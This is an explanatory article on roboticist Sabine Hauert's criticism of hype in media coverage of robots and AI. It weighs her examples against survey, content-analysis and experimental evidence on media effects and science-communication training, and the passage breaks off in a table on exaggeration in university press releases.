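# Sabine Hauert on hype and evidence in media coverage of AI and robotics

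## What does Sabine Hauert say is wrong with coverage of robots and AI?

Sabine Hauert is Professor of Swarm Engineering at the University of Bristol. She works on swarm robotics, the design of many simple robots whose local interactions produce useful group behaviour, as when ants form a trail to food without a leader. Since at least 2015 she has also publicly criticised how news outlets and films portray robots and artificial intelligence (AI). She objects mainly to hype, which is the portrayal of a technology beyond what the evidence supports, whether by inflating hopes or feeding fears.

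Hauert studied computer science at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. Her online CV, Hauert Lab's *Sabine Hauert*, then lists an exchange year at Carnegie Mellon University, where she worked on football-playing robot dogs; a doctorate at EPFL from 2006 to 2011 on swarms of flying robots; three years at MIT on nanoparticles that work together against cancer; and a lectureship at Bristol from 2014. She is now a professor there. Her current projects, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Sabine Hauert*, include a five-year project on robot swarms for city logistics that began in September 2025. When the University of Bristol announced her honorary OBE, a British state honour, in 2026, Hauert said she looked forward to supporting science communication as well as robotics.

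She has done that for about as long as she has done research. In 2006 her doctoral supervisor, Dario Floreano, and several of his students, including Hauert, started a podcast called "Talking Robots" (Robohub, 2019). It grew into the podcast of Robohub, a non-profit site that Hauert co-founded, online since 2012, which connects robotics researchers with the public. Robohub's *Sabine Hauert* lists her as executive trustee of both Robohub and AIhub, its sister site for AI research. She therefore has a stake in the argument, since she helps run outlets that let researchers bypass the press she criticises. She calls the remedy "dehyping", and used the word as the title of her TEDx Berlin talk, which Robohub posted as *Dehyping robotics* (2016).

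### A trillion killer nanobots

Hauert's best-known example is a line from the press about her own research. She quoted it in *Dehyping robotics* (Hauert, 2017), an article for the magazine *Society Now*: "Sabine Hauert wants to inject cancer patients with a trillion killer nanobots." The line came from WIRED in 2015, though she did not name the outlet. She granted that the reporters meant robots that kill cancer, and added "but still..."

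Whether the complaint is fair depends on what the particles are, which Hauert had explained in Robohub's *Crowdsourcing new strategies for cancer treatment* (2013). Ordinary chemotherapy drugs seep out of the bloodstream all over the body and attack healthy cells along with the tumour. Nanoparticles measure roughly 5 to 500 nanometres, slightly bigger than drug molecules. They tend to stay inside healthy vessels but can leak through the large pores in a tumour's vessels, so they collect there. Engineers can load them with a drug, coat them with molecules that bind to cancer cells, or make them from a material that heats up under a laser. None of this requires an onboard computer. A particle's size, coating and cargo determine how it moves and what it reacts to, which Hauert called "embodied intelligence". The swarm behaviour comes from trillions of particles meeting millions of cells.

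The most developed experiment in the 2013 article came from colleagues in the same MIT laboratory, who published it in 2011. They let gold nanoparticles gather in the tumours of mice and heated them with a laser, which damaged the surrounding tissue. The damage marked the target for a second wave of particles, which were built to bind to damaged tissue and accumulated in higher numbers. Hauert's own work was at an earlier stage. Her team had a simulator of a small region of a tumour and an online game, NanoDoc, in which the public could design particles and try them in the simulator. The team planned to test the best designs on artificial tissue in a chip and on Kilobots, small cheap robots from a Harvard laboratory that stood in for the particles.

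Compared with that research, most of WIRED's line is accurate. The number is about right, or even low, since Hauert spoke of ten trillion particles in 2019. The particles are meant to kill, but their targets are tumour cells. "Nanobots" is a loose word for particles with no processor, but Hauert can hardly blame WIRED for using it. Her 2013 article has "Towards swarming nanobots" in its title, and her CV includes talks called "Swarming Nanobots for Cancer Applications". The University of Bristol's *Nanomedicine* calls the same kind of particle a "smart delivery vehicle", which would have made the headline clearer but duller.

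The phrasing is still bad. "Killer" sits a few words from "patients", and the tumour isn't mentioned. The line isn't flatly false, since Hauert did hope that such particles would one day reach patients, but it makes that day sound misleadingly near. The evidence in 2013 came from simulations and mice. In 2022 and 2023, Hauert and two co-authors were still publishing on how to regulate and guide a first trial in humans, as the publications in the University of Bristol's *SWARM study* show.

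CNN's October 2016 film about the same research is awkward for Hauert's case. Perlongo (2016), in *How swarm technology could help fight cancer*, shared it with Robohub's readers without complaint, along with a one-line description of Hauert as "an engineer using swarm technology to build smarter robots and fight cancer." The tone is sober, but "using" implies that the technology is already being used to fight cancer, whereas WIRED wrote only "wants to". Given the state of the research in 2016, this description overstates the work more than WIRED's lurid one does.

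More broadly, Hauert argued in 2017 that science fiction and "the monetisation of clicks" drove much of the recent coverage. She exempted the "excellent journalists covering important issues in robotics". She gave no count of good and bad articles, so her criticism rests on her experience as a researcher and editor. Her figures came from a Royal Society survey on machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data instead of being programmed rule by rule. They cover what the public knew and where people had heard it.

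### The list of 2016

Hauert gave a fuller version of the complaint in November 2016. Robohub (2016) had asked seven people for their pet peeves about public perceptions of robotics and AI, and she named four.

Hauert's top complaint was hype. She wrote that media portrayals often fail to match what is achievable today: "There is too much science fiction, too few facts." Her next complaint was that people were opportunistically using robotics as a "sales gimmick" to sell conferences, media and products with little connection to robots, and to raise money for institutions that want to prevent a "robopocalypse". The fundraising criticism applies to campaigners about existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Hauert would rather the public discuss near-term concerns, meaning harms from AI that exists or will soon reach users, such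 as fraud, bias and job loss.

Hauert's other two peeves are about robotics itself. One is that useful robots are very hard to build outside a laboratory. She had recently tried to buy off-the-shelf flying robots for swarm experiments, assuming the technology had matured in the six years since her PhD. The individual machines were much better, but the problems of making them work as a swarm "were exactly the same". Her last peeve is that robotics has too few women and people from minorities.

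Hauert connects both of these to journalism, though neither is a fault of it. She thinks talk of a robot takeover is out of touch because the work is difficult. In 2017 she suggested, without citing a study, that press coverage could affect which students choose science and engineering. Her point about difficulty has held up better than most technical judgements from 2016. In November 2026, Robohub carried the news that the AI100 report, a long-running academic review of the field, lists embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body) among the open grand challenges.

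Some complaints that readers might credit to Hauert came from colleagues. Kassie Perlongo, Robohub's managing editor, objected to Terminator pictures beside every story about a new robot. Frank Tobe, who edited *The Robot Report*, blamed media spin and said that outlets present AI as threatening because it makes for better headlines. Samantha Payne of Open Bionics, which makes artificial arms, pointed out that the press kept reporting "mind-controlled" bionic arms when all of these arms work by sensing muscles. Payne's complaint is the most useful because anyone can check the error, and it is more specific than anything on Hauert's list.

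### Science fiction

Hauert has observed that when talk turns to sabotage, people go straight to asking how someone might hack a robot swarm into doing something awful, because they know that story from fiction. She was speaking in 2019 on *Sabine Hauert on Swarming Across Scales*, an episode of *Complexity*, the podcast of the Santa Fe Institute, an American centre for research on complex systems. The host had remarked that many people first met swarm robotics in *The Matrix Revolutions*. Hauert said "I love science fiction. I really do", but noted that there are "so many shows that have swarms gone wrong", including the British television series *Black Mirror*. She said Robohub had written "a whole take down" of one *Black Mirror* episode.

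In December 2016, Robohub (2016) published a conversation among its team about "Hated in the Nation", an episode in which a hacker turns artificial pollinating bees into killers. Hauert began by saying that "not everything in the episode is entirely crazy". If pollinators decline, she said, engineers may well want artificial ones, though these need not look like bees. She then described what the technology lacked in 2016. A Harvard project called RoboBees had produced some of the best miniature flyers in the world, but control was limited to turning them left and right in a laboratory. They could not have coped with wind, and they lacked the energy to fly far. Nobody knew how to keep such large numbers of flyers in contact with one another and with their hives.

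The sharpest technical criticism came from a colleague, Ioannis, who pointed out that one central computer controls the bees in the episode, so they are a large fleet of remote-controlled machines rather than a swarm. Hauert agreed, and added that a properly decentralised system would have been harder to hack, because it would not involve loading large amounts of code onto every bee. She thought the people in the story were at fault, and that the lesson was to make such technology secure. She also called it "a very bad idea" to weaponise swarms, but judged in 2016 that a more capable single system would be much easier to turn into a weapon, "at least today".

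Hauert accepts a drama about killer bees, and even sees a point in it. She objects when a reporter presents the plot as news. Within days of the episode's release, Ronson, in *'Black Mirror' Killer Bee Drones Are Coming for You IRL*, told readers of the website Inverse that Harvard engineers were working on such drones, adding "Yes, really." According to Hauert, the engineers had a robot intended for pollination that could barely steer indoors. This is a better example than the nanobots because the Inverse headline would have misled anyone who believed it about what Harvard was building, while WIRED's line would have misled them only about timing.

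Hauert said in 2019 that fiction also has such a hold because hardly anyone has met a robot, a cause that doesn't involve journalists. When she asks audiences who has one at home or at work, almost nobody does, apart from the occasional robot vacuum cleaner. She noticed that when her students interviewed firefighters, warehouse workers and bridge inspectors about their jobs, Terminator stopped coming up once they were discussing how to find a crack in a particular bridge. This two-way contact, in which researchers also listen, is called public engagement, and Hauert said she had spent ten years explaining robots before she saw the need for it.

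Researchers can also fall into the habits Hauert criticises. Anthropomorphism means describing machines as if they had human thoughts, feelings or intentions, for example by writing that a swarm "wants" something. Hauert admitted in the same interview that it is hard to avoid with swarms. Her robots turn red or blue as they settle on a collective choice, and her students like to claim that the robots are deciding football matches. She warned against taking such systems as good models of how people make decisions.

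### Hopes as well as fears

In 2016 and 2017, most of Hauert's examples were of fears about killer robots, lost jobs and the apocalypse. She was less concerned about hopeful claims. Her 2017 article on dehyping opens with promises, including safer and greener roads, robot helpers that keep old people independent, and farms that feed ten billion. She says only near the end that many of these goals "are years away" and that robots are "only good at very specific tasks". She also described dehyping as "showing the potential of the technology", which a sceptic could fairly call promotion.

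With generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, Hauert's concern shifted to exaggerated promises. In October 2024 AIhub (2024) published a panel discussion, chaired by Hauert, on whether the excitement about generative AI was over. She asked why industry seemed nervous: "Is it that we've promised too much?" She thought people had "gone too much for 'it can do everything'", when the technology could be very useful in specific contexts if someone framed the task well. She thought robotics could help because a robot has to perform a particular job well. At the end she spoke of "inflated expectations about what the technology can do" and said that AIhub's role might be to make them more realistic.

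On the same panel, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University gave an example of hopeful hype affecting how much money companies raise. The founder of a robotics company had told him that rival start-ups were raising three or four times as much by putting a language model on top of robots the founder considered inferior. The account is second-hand and comes from a competitor.

Later evidence on Hauert's 2024 judgement is mixed. AI systems now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Scott Aaronson (October 2026) recounted in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that month, along with a version for a proof-checking program. The conjecture is a central problem about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard questions, and few people in 2024 would have called proving it a modest, well-framed use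 of AI. But when Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, gave six recent models tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

Hauert was right that AI could not do everything, and on Epoch's evidence it still can't. But her phrase "very specific contexts" is out of date, because AI now works in many contexts and matches the top of human ability in some of them. One could still defend her point about framing. A formal proof is about as well framed as a task can be, since the statement is exact and a program checks the answer, while Epoch's research tasks leave much more to judgement, and the models fell short on them. Her suggestion that AI's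 scope is modest no longer holds, so anyone who quotes the 2024 panel today should give its date.

Her view of robots has changed less. In a panel on humanoid robots that AIhub (2026) published on 4 November 2026, Hauert described how the exhibition floors at the big robotics conferences had gone from drones to robot dogs to "hands and humanoids". She called the hardware "very exciting" but said, "I don't know that we need humanoids for everything." She still prefers robots built for one task, and suggested that a general ability might come from many different robots working together, which fits her work on swarms. She also said that humanoids are "boosting the field" and that other kinds of robot can use some of their technology.

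Joydeep Biswas, who works on humanoids at the University of Texas at Austin, was blunter on the same panel. Biswas said it is "absolutely not the case" that humanoids work today, which is an assumption behind the argument that they could use human tools and workplaces unchanged. For moving a block, a wheeled base is steadier and far easier to plan for. The roboticist Rodney Brooks goes further in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, which argues that the present machines will never become dexterous, despite the hundreds of millions or perhaps billions of dollars being spent on training them. Robots built for a single task have done well. In May 2026, Robohub reported that Ace, a table-tennis robot from Sony AI, had become the first robot to beat elite human players in a competitive physical sport.

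Hauert also appeared on a podcast about researchers' careers, the UK-RAS Network's *Human Stories Behind the Robot* (2026). Robohub's notice for the episode describes her path from early experiments with flying swarms to technologies that could fight wildfires, monitor environments and "transform cancer treatment". This time the wording came from Hauert's own site. Even with the "could", it is a large promise when researchers were still working out the rules for a first human trial in 2023.

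## Does media coverage shape what the public believes about AI?

Hauert thinks poor coverage does damage because the public learns about robots and AI from it. In the 2017 article on dehyping, she wrote that headlines and popular science fiction "are largely driving the public's understanding" of the technology. She stated this as fact and supported it with three survey figures. She was more cautious about the effects, saying that this could influence policy, which students go into science and engineering, whether research turns into products, and whether people use them.

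### The Royal Society survey

The figures came from a project on machine learning that the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, launched in November 2015. Hauert sat on the project's working group. The Society hired the polling company Ipsos MORI, which interviewed 978 people aged 15 and over in their homes across Great Britain in January and February 2016. The results appeared in the company's report *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017).

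Hauert quoted the survey correctly. When interviewers asked people if they had ever heard of "Machine Learning", 9% said yes. The interviewers then explained the term and described eight uses of it, and 89% of people had heard of at least one. The best known were computers that recognise speech (76%) and driverless vehicles (75%). Interviewers then asked the 866 people who knew of at least one use where they had heard about them, and allowed several answers. Of those people, 75% named mainstream media, such as television, newspapers and magazines, and 21% named entertainment, such as books, films and video games.

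Hauert left out online media, such as blogs, podcasts and social networks, which came between those two at 34%. Entertainment was therefore third at 21%, barely ahead of family and friends at 19%. The 21% could be too low, because people may not think of a film as somewhere they "heard about" a real technology. Even so, the survey supports the "headlines" half of her sentence much better than the science fiction half.

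A larger difficulty is that the question was only about where people had heard of these technologies. Someone who had watched a careful television report on driverless cars and someone who had read about a robot apocalypse would both have answered "mainstream media". People also don't necessarily believe the claims they hear. After the interviewers read out a short case for and against machine learning, 29% of people thought the benefits were bigger, 29% thought the risks were bigger, and 36% thought they were equal. These answers suggest that the public wasn't terrified, but they don't rule out an effect from media coverage, since nobody knows what the same people would have thought without it.

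The figures have also been overstated. The Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, published an account of a seminar at which Hauert used them to argue for a "dehyped" debate. According to that account, three in four people "relied on" the mainstream media to inform them, but the survey respondents had said only that they had heard of something there.

Ipsos MORI also ran weekend workshops in Birmingham and London and evening groups in Oxford and Huddersfield, which give a better idea of where people's worries came from. Participants often pictured robots when they first heard the words "machine learning", as Hauert would expect. But when they explained their concerns, they often cited technology they used. An Oxford participant pointed to supermarket self-checkouts as evidence that machines were taking jobs. A Londoner had no faith in machine learning because her phone's autocorrect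 kept getting simple words wrong. Others thought recommendations from Amazon and Netflix would narrow people's tastes.

A few remarks did sound like a film plot. One Londoner imagined that a machine would soon send off "anyone who speaks out against the system". The organisers had chosen the examples for discussion, which must have steered the talk, and Ipsos MORI warned that such workshops illustrate opinions but cannot show how common they are. Still, the workshops suggest that people's worries in 2016 did not come only from the media.

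### What the news contains

Hauert's early examples were mostly frightening, but researchers who counted articles soon afterwards found a lot of promotion. In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen and Nielsen analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British outlets. According to the Reuters Institute's December 2018 announcement of the study, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, including running shoes and sex robots. A third of the articles drew on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior staff. That was nearly twice as many as drew on academics and six times as many as drew on government.

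These are counts of subjects and sources, so they don't show what share of articles were hopeful or fearful. But Brennen and Nielsen also found that journalists rarely questioned whether AI was the best solution to the problem. British readers in 2018 probably read promotional claims about AI at least as often as predictions of disaster. This fits Hauert's complaint about robotics as a "sales gimmick" better than her complaint about apocalyptic coverage.

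Later studies cover the period when chatbots became popular. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles that outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to pick out every negative effect of AI in each article, and it found at least one in 16,312 articles (38%). They then sorted the effects into six categories. Societal risks ranked first, followed by legal and rights-related risks. Existential risk ranked fifth, ahead only of environmental risk. News outlets were therefore already giving most of their attention to harms other than extinction, which is roughly what Hauert had asked for. However, the team could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles on its final list, because the rest were missing or behind paywalls and sign-up pages.

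North American news articles about AI are often negative, but less often than articles on other subjects. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 that came up in the same search but were mainly about something else. The articles were published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Two language models classified the tone of each article. A North American article about AI had a 33.1% chance of being negative, compared with 40.8% for the comparison articles. In the other regions, the figure for AI articles was between 12.8% and 14.7%.

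Piper and Pearman also used the models to identify the moral of each story. North American articles on AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those elsewhere to carry a cautionary moral, such as one about risk, regulation or harm. After the researchers adjusted for tone, the gap shrank to 5 points. Most of the extra caution is therefore associated with the general tone of North American news, and a smaller part seems specific to AI. The study includes no British outlets and stops two years before the polls of autumn 2026.

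None of these studies checked whether the articles were accurate, so none measures hype. An article's tone doesn't determine whether it is accurate. Counting articles also doesn't show which ones people read. In the Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2025*, one speaker said that most stories focus on products and capabilities. Another, Victoria Nash, who directs the Oxford Internet Institute, thought that negative stories drive most of the attention and that positive ones are missing. Both could be right if outlets mostly publish product news and readers mostly click on negative stories. That would support Hauert's remark about the "monetisation of clicks", but both speakers were giving informed impressions rather than measurements.

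### Tests on readers and viewers

Writers on this subject often mistake a description of news coverage for evidence of its effect on the audience. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, presents it as confirmed that changes in the tone of reporting influence public sentiment. Its evidence is an analysis of thirty years of *New York Times* articles, which can show only what the newspaper printed. The review also cites European surveys in which differences in media framing correlate with differences in opinion. These are more relevant, but public opinion could be shaping the coverage, since editors write for their existing readers.

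An experiment avoids this problem. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026) gave 1,150 people in Germany a made-up newspaper article about robots that work alongside people in factories. Each article had a headline and three to five sentences on accidents, jobs or workers' autonomy. The researchers randomly assigned both the subject and whether the article was favourable or unfavourable. One favourable headline said that assembly robots reduce the danger of accidents. Participants then rated the risks, benefits and overall value of such robots in general.

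The tone of the article shifted all three ratings and changed how people weighed risks against benefits. After a favourable article, perceived risks and benefits counted separately towards the overall value people gave the robots. After an unfavourable one, both counted for more. The regression coefficient for risk went from about −0.52 to −0.69, and the one for benefits from 0.45 to 0.63. The two also interacted, so people who saw high risks gave the robots less credit for their benefits.

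This study is the best support for Hauert's causal claim, because it shows that a few sentences in a newspaper can change opinions about robots. It doesn't show that the change lasts, since participants gave their ratings in the same sitting. It also tests tone rather than exaggeration, and an accurate report of a factory accident would presumably have changed readers' opinions too.

All six articles carried the same picture, so the experiment couldn't test whether images have an effect of their own. Many people in the field think they do. Better Images of AI, a non-profit that offers editors free alternatives to stock pictures, argues that white humanoid robots, glowing blue brains and scenes borrowed from science fiction make AI look more human and more capable than it is. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal argued in *The Whiteness of AI* (2020) that the robots in stock pictures and films are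 usually white in race as well as in colour, which leaves other people out of the imagined future. These readings are plausible, but they don't show what viewers come to believe from the pictures.

Brauner and colleagues describe an earlier study, by two of them and a co-author, that comes closer. It varied a robot's appearance and whether it was used in a factory or in care. Both affected people's trust, which was highest for factory robots that looked like machines. The difference in trust between humanlike and machinelike robots was much bigger in care. So a robot's appearance can change how much people trust that robot, but the critics of stock pictures need evidence that a humanoid printed above an article about, say, fraud detection software changes what readers think the software does.

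### Worry in 2026

By 2026, public opinion of AI looks much more negative than in the Royal Society survey, which found an even split, although the best recent polls are American and use different questions. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five random-sample surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in all of them. The size of the gap depended heavily on the wording. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle answer in June, 37% chose it, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. When Quinnipiac University asked in March whether AI would do more harm or good, 55% expected more harm and 34% expected more good.

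In September Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". According to Roser, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The question introduces the idea of extinction, and "somewhat concerned" may not mean much, so the combined 73% shouldn't be read as the share of Americans who regularly worry about it. Unease was also widespread in a poll with a less dramatic question. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 64% of 2,140 adults held that view in late September, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly.

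The timing of the rise in concern about AI gives only a rough clue to its cause. In the Pew Research Center's yearly series, the share of people more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so people began using chatbots and reading about them at about the same time, and a yearly poll cannot separate the effects of the coverage from those of using the chatbots.

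Polls from 2026 suggest that direct experience of AI has not calmed the public. Hauert noted that few people have met a robot, but by 2026 many had used a chatbot. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that use had risen substantially since 2024, to about one adult in four every day, yet majorities still thought AI was advancing too quickly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reported rising use and worsening views. In Gallup's survey with Bentley University, attitudes worsened in 2026 after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. Nearly half of those under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

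Yet Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) found that young people are also the most likely to use chatbots. The same poll found highly positive opinions among the small group who used AI most often. Heavy use may win people over, or enthusiasts may use AI more. But familiarity alone doesn't remove worry. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reported Gallup's finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful, though countries differ in many other ways, including their press.

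The source of the worry probably depends on what people are worried about. Someone can form a view about jobs from their own workplace. But using a chatbot to draft emails doesn't teach anyone that AI might threaten human survival. That idea has to reach people through news, social media, films or conversation, so the media almost certainly do help spread it. People can still be correctly informed by what they learn from the media. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) described AI escaping human control as "once the stuff of science fiction" and now a more pressing concern. They reported that even leaders of companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown. A reader who started to worry on learning this would have got the worry from a headline, as Hauert said in 2017, but from one about a real event.

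Opinions about AI also differ by party. Labow found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), also from September, 53% of Democrats called the risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Both parties' supporters live with the same technology and events, so the gap must come largely from their values, their leaders or the news they choose. Allaham and colleagues found that outlets with different politics stressed different risks, which makes the news a plausible cause but doesn't prove it.

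Low uptake is the easiest to check of the consequences Hauert feared, and it hasn't happened with chatbots. Their use went up while public opinion got worse. However, she was writing mainly about robots, and someone who will try a free chatbot despite misgivings may still refuse to get into a driverless car.

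## What does Hauert ask researchers to do, and does it work?

Hauert wants researchers to answer bad coverage by speaking for themselves. She made this case in May 2015 in "Shape the debate, don't shy from it", one of four short comments by AI researchers that the journal *Nature* published together. She wrote that hyped headlines had annoyed some researchers so much that they had stopped talking to the media or the public altogether. That left the public with a mostly one-sided discussion, in which people heard that robots would take their jobs and that AI might threaten their existence. She gave no figures for how many researchers had withdrawn.

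She named four hurdles. Many researchers had never tweeted, blogged or made a video. Outreach was one more task for people with little time. Building a following big enough to justify the effort could take years. Universities and funders rarely gave researchers credit for outreach when awarding grants or permanent posts.

Hauert's remedy was training, support and incentives. Robohub already ran crash courses at conferences, paired researchers with professional communicators and published the results to its existing readers. Researchers kept control of the final article. She also proposed that AI and robotics organisations worldwide pool a small part of their budgets, "say 0.1%", for joint communication, so a laboratory that spends £1 million a year would pay £1,000. She wanted funders and universities to count shares, views, comments and likes as well as citations when they assess researchers.

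### One result, three audiences

The training has become more organised since then. Robohub and AIhub launched Scicomm, a joint training project, in November 2021 (AIhub, *We are delighted to announce the launch of Scicomm*, 2021). A week earlier, AIhub's trustees had published ten tips in *How to avoid hype when promoting your AI research* (2021). They signed the list as a group, so nobody can credit a particular tip to Hauert.

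Some of the tips are predictable: be specific, avoid "best" and "first" without supporting context, write a catchy but accurate headline, use pictures from the research and don't describe software as if it were a person. The trustees also ask for information that researchers often leave out: the computing cost, funding and conflicts of interest, and any outside equipment, such as motion capture, that a demonstration relied on. Disclosing the equipment is especially useful in robotics, because a drone that flies across a laboratory may depend on cameras around the room to work out where it is, and someone watching the video would not know.

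Joe Daly, AIhub's engagement manager, wrote a companion guide for readers, *How to spot AI hype* (2021). Daly's examples include promises ("AI will completely revolutionise healthcare") and scares ("Terrifying future for millions of workers"). Daly advises readers to ask who benefits from the hype and to notice words like "may" and "could", which imply limits without specifying them. Two of the tips are weaker. Daly treats emotive language as a sign of inaccuracy, but an accurate report of a serious harm can be upsetting. Daly also suggests that a story with no journal or conference paper behind it is more likely to be all hype, a test that works for research news but works badly for accidents, lawsuits and layoffs.

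In February 2025, Lucy Smith of AIhub and Michael Littman of Brown University taught an hour-long course at AAAI, a major AI conference. Their slides, *Science communication for AI researchers* (2025), give three descriptions of a study in which a team led by Suzuki used machine learning to examine how a material's structure relates to its properties.

Writing for physicists and machine-learning researchers, Smith and Littman said that the team had taken "a self-supervised deep learning approach" and produced material embeddings from the crystal structures of more than 120,000 materials. This is short and exact, but a reader who doesn't know the terms gets almost nothing from it. "Self-supervised" means that the software trained without people labelling the examples first, and an embedding is a list of numbers that represents a material.

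For readers of magazines like WIRED, they replaced the embedding with a description of a space with many dimensions. The software places each material at a point there, and materials that lie close together have similar properties, such as magnetism or superconductivity. This is the best of the three versions because an outsider can understand it, but it no longer mentions that the software worked from crystal structures. It also makes the result sound tidier, because "the closer, the more similar" is a stronger claim than saying the team captured relationships between structure and properties.

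In the version for a general audience, which leaves out the space, the algorithm groups materials by the similarity of their properties, much as a streaming service suggests films like the ones you have seen. The comparison is familiar and makes the use of the research obvious. But a reader would probably assume that scientists already knew all the properties and the software just sorted the materials by them. The point was to learn about properties from structure, so this version is the easiest to follow but loses the reason the result matters.

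None of the three versions mentions a limitation. Smith and Littman tell researchers to make limitations clear, and one of the nine questions they suggest answering is "What are the limitations of your contribution?" But for a social media post, they mark only the questions about the problem and the contribution as the minimum. A researcher who follows that advice can leave the limitations out of the format that strangers are most likely to see.

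The first two versions still use "learn", which is harder to avoid than "decides" or "understands", the words the slides warn against. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, points out that the term goes back to a 1959 paper about a program that played draughts, and that outsiders may still take it to imply thought. Wilson advises researchers to explain what such a word means in context and to tolerate some shorthand from the public.

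The courses continued in 2026. Smith (2026), in *An introduction to science communication at #AAAI2026*, announced a 90-minute session in Singapore in January, and IEEE ICRA's *Science Communication Crash Course* (2026) lists Hauert among the presenters of a one-hour session at a robotics conference in June. According to IEEE RAS's *Online workshop*, a notice from an international robotics society for a course with Hauert as a speaker, most roboticists don't communicate with the public because they lack skills, time and reach. These were also three of the four hurdles in 2015. The notice doesn't include the fourth, credit from employers, which a workshop can't supply.

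### The turn to listening

By 2019 Hauert thought explaining was only part of a researcher's job. After ten years of urging experts to tell their story, she said on *Complexity*, "I realize we need to do the opposite" and listen much more to the public. She credited her work with the Royal Society for changing her mind, and said she was still learning the methods for doing this because she isn't a social scientist.

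This is why all her new PhD students now began by interviewing people such as firefighters, warehouse workers and bridge inspectors. They asked what the job involved, what people cared about, where they needed help and what they thought of robots and swarms. Hauert found the firefighters very open to technology, partly because their media officer often knew how to fly a drone. People wanted to keep the parts of the job that used their expertise, but didn't care about others, such as stacking boxes. This is more useful to an engineer than knowing that the public is worried, because the engineer can use it to decide which task to give the robot.

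Interviews like these have a narrower purpose than public debate. The project already exists when the student arrives, so a warehouse worker can influence what the robot does more easily than whether it gets built. Hauert also said that she wanted technology "that doesn't have a backlash", which is a reason for a developer to listen. Still, she went further than giving advice and changed how every project in her group starts.

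The courses have changed less. Smith's outline for January 2026 has nine topics, from social media to working with journalists. None is about listening, although the 2025 slides mention a London council's AI workshops for residents. This omission is common in the field. *Analysis of Inclusivity of Published Science Communication Curricula for Scientists* sorted 81 published training programmes by how they expect scientists to deal with the public. The largest group, 40.7%, followed the "deficit" model, in which experts fill gaps in the public's knowledge.

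### Tests of training

The most careful test of communication training found that it had little effect. For *Assessment by Audiences Shows Little Effect of Science Communication Training*, Rubega, Burgio and colleagues (2020) taught a 15-week course at the University of Connecticut in three successive years. The 29 trainees, nearly all graduate students in science and related subjects, studied the theory and gave interviews to journalism students. They then read the students' news stories, which showed them where they had failed to get their meaning across. The researchers matched each trainee with a similar student who didn't take the course. At the start and end of term, everyone had up to three minutes on camera to answer the question "How does the scientific process work?" Undergraduates each watched one video and rated it for clarity, engagement and credibility.

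The trainees' scores rose by about a fifth to a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The untrained students improved too, and the difference between the groups was too small to attribute to the course. The trainees thought they had improved more than their scores showed. In the two years when the researchers asked, they gave themselves a median of 5.37 for engaging an audience, while the audience gave them 3.40.

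The groups were small, the students weren't talking about their own research, and the raters disagreed widely about the same speaker. The raters also weren't tested on what they had understood. In *What Did They Learn?*, Capers, Oeldorf-Hirsch and colleagues (2022) therefore analysed what the same students had said and done in the videos. The trainees used less jargon after the course, but they told no more stories and their sentences were no simpler. Smiling was associated with better scores, even for clarity, so the ratings may partly have reflected how likeable the speakers seemed.

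Other studies are more encouraging but have no control group. In *Speaking about science* (2018), Clarkson, Houghton and colleagues found that outside reviewers saw better technique after a student-run course at the University of Washington. *How to talk about science in ways that are comprehensible and interesting?* (2025) followed 44 master's students in Germany, who gained knowledge and confidence and made more effort to interest their listeners. The Connecticut trainees also improved, and their course would have looked modestly successful without the recordings of untrained students for comparison.

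Hauert's courses last between one and three hours. The Connecticut team thought that if a whole semester didn't work, short seminars were probably no better on their own. Rubega told UConn Today, in *Testing the Success of Their Communication Class, Scientists are Surprised* (2021), that the students had clearly learned what good communication should look like, but that knowing this is different from doing it. A short course could still get people to write a first blog post, which is the hurdle Hauert put first. None of the studies measured whether trained researchers exaggerate less, which is the question that matters most for her argument.

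### Where exaggeration starts

Research on health news offers better evidence about exaggeration, and universities bear much of the blame. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. It compared each release, and any news stories about it, with the original scientific paper, and counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than that paper did.

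| Type of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it when the release was exaggerated | News stories with it when the release wasn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A correlation presented as a cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal, cell or simulation results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

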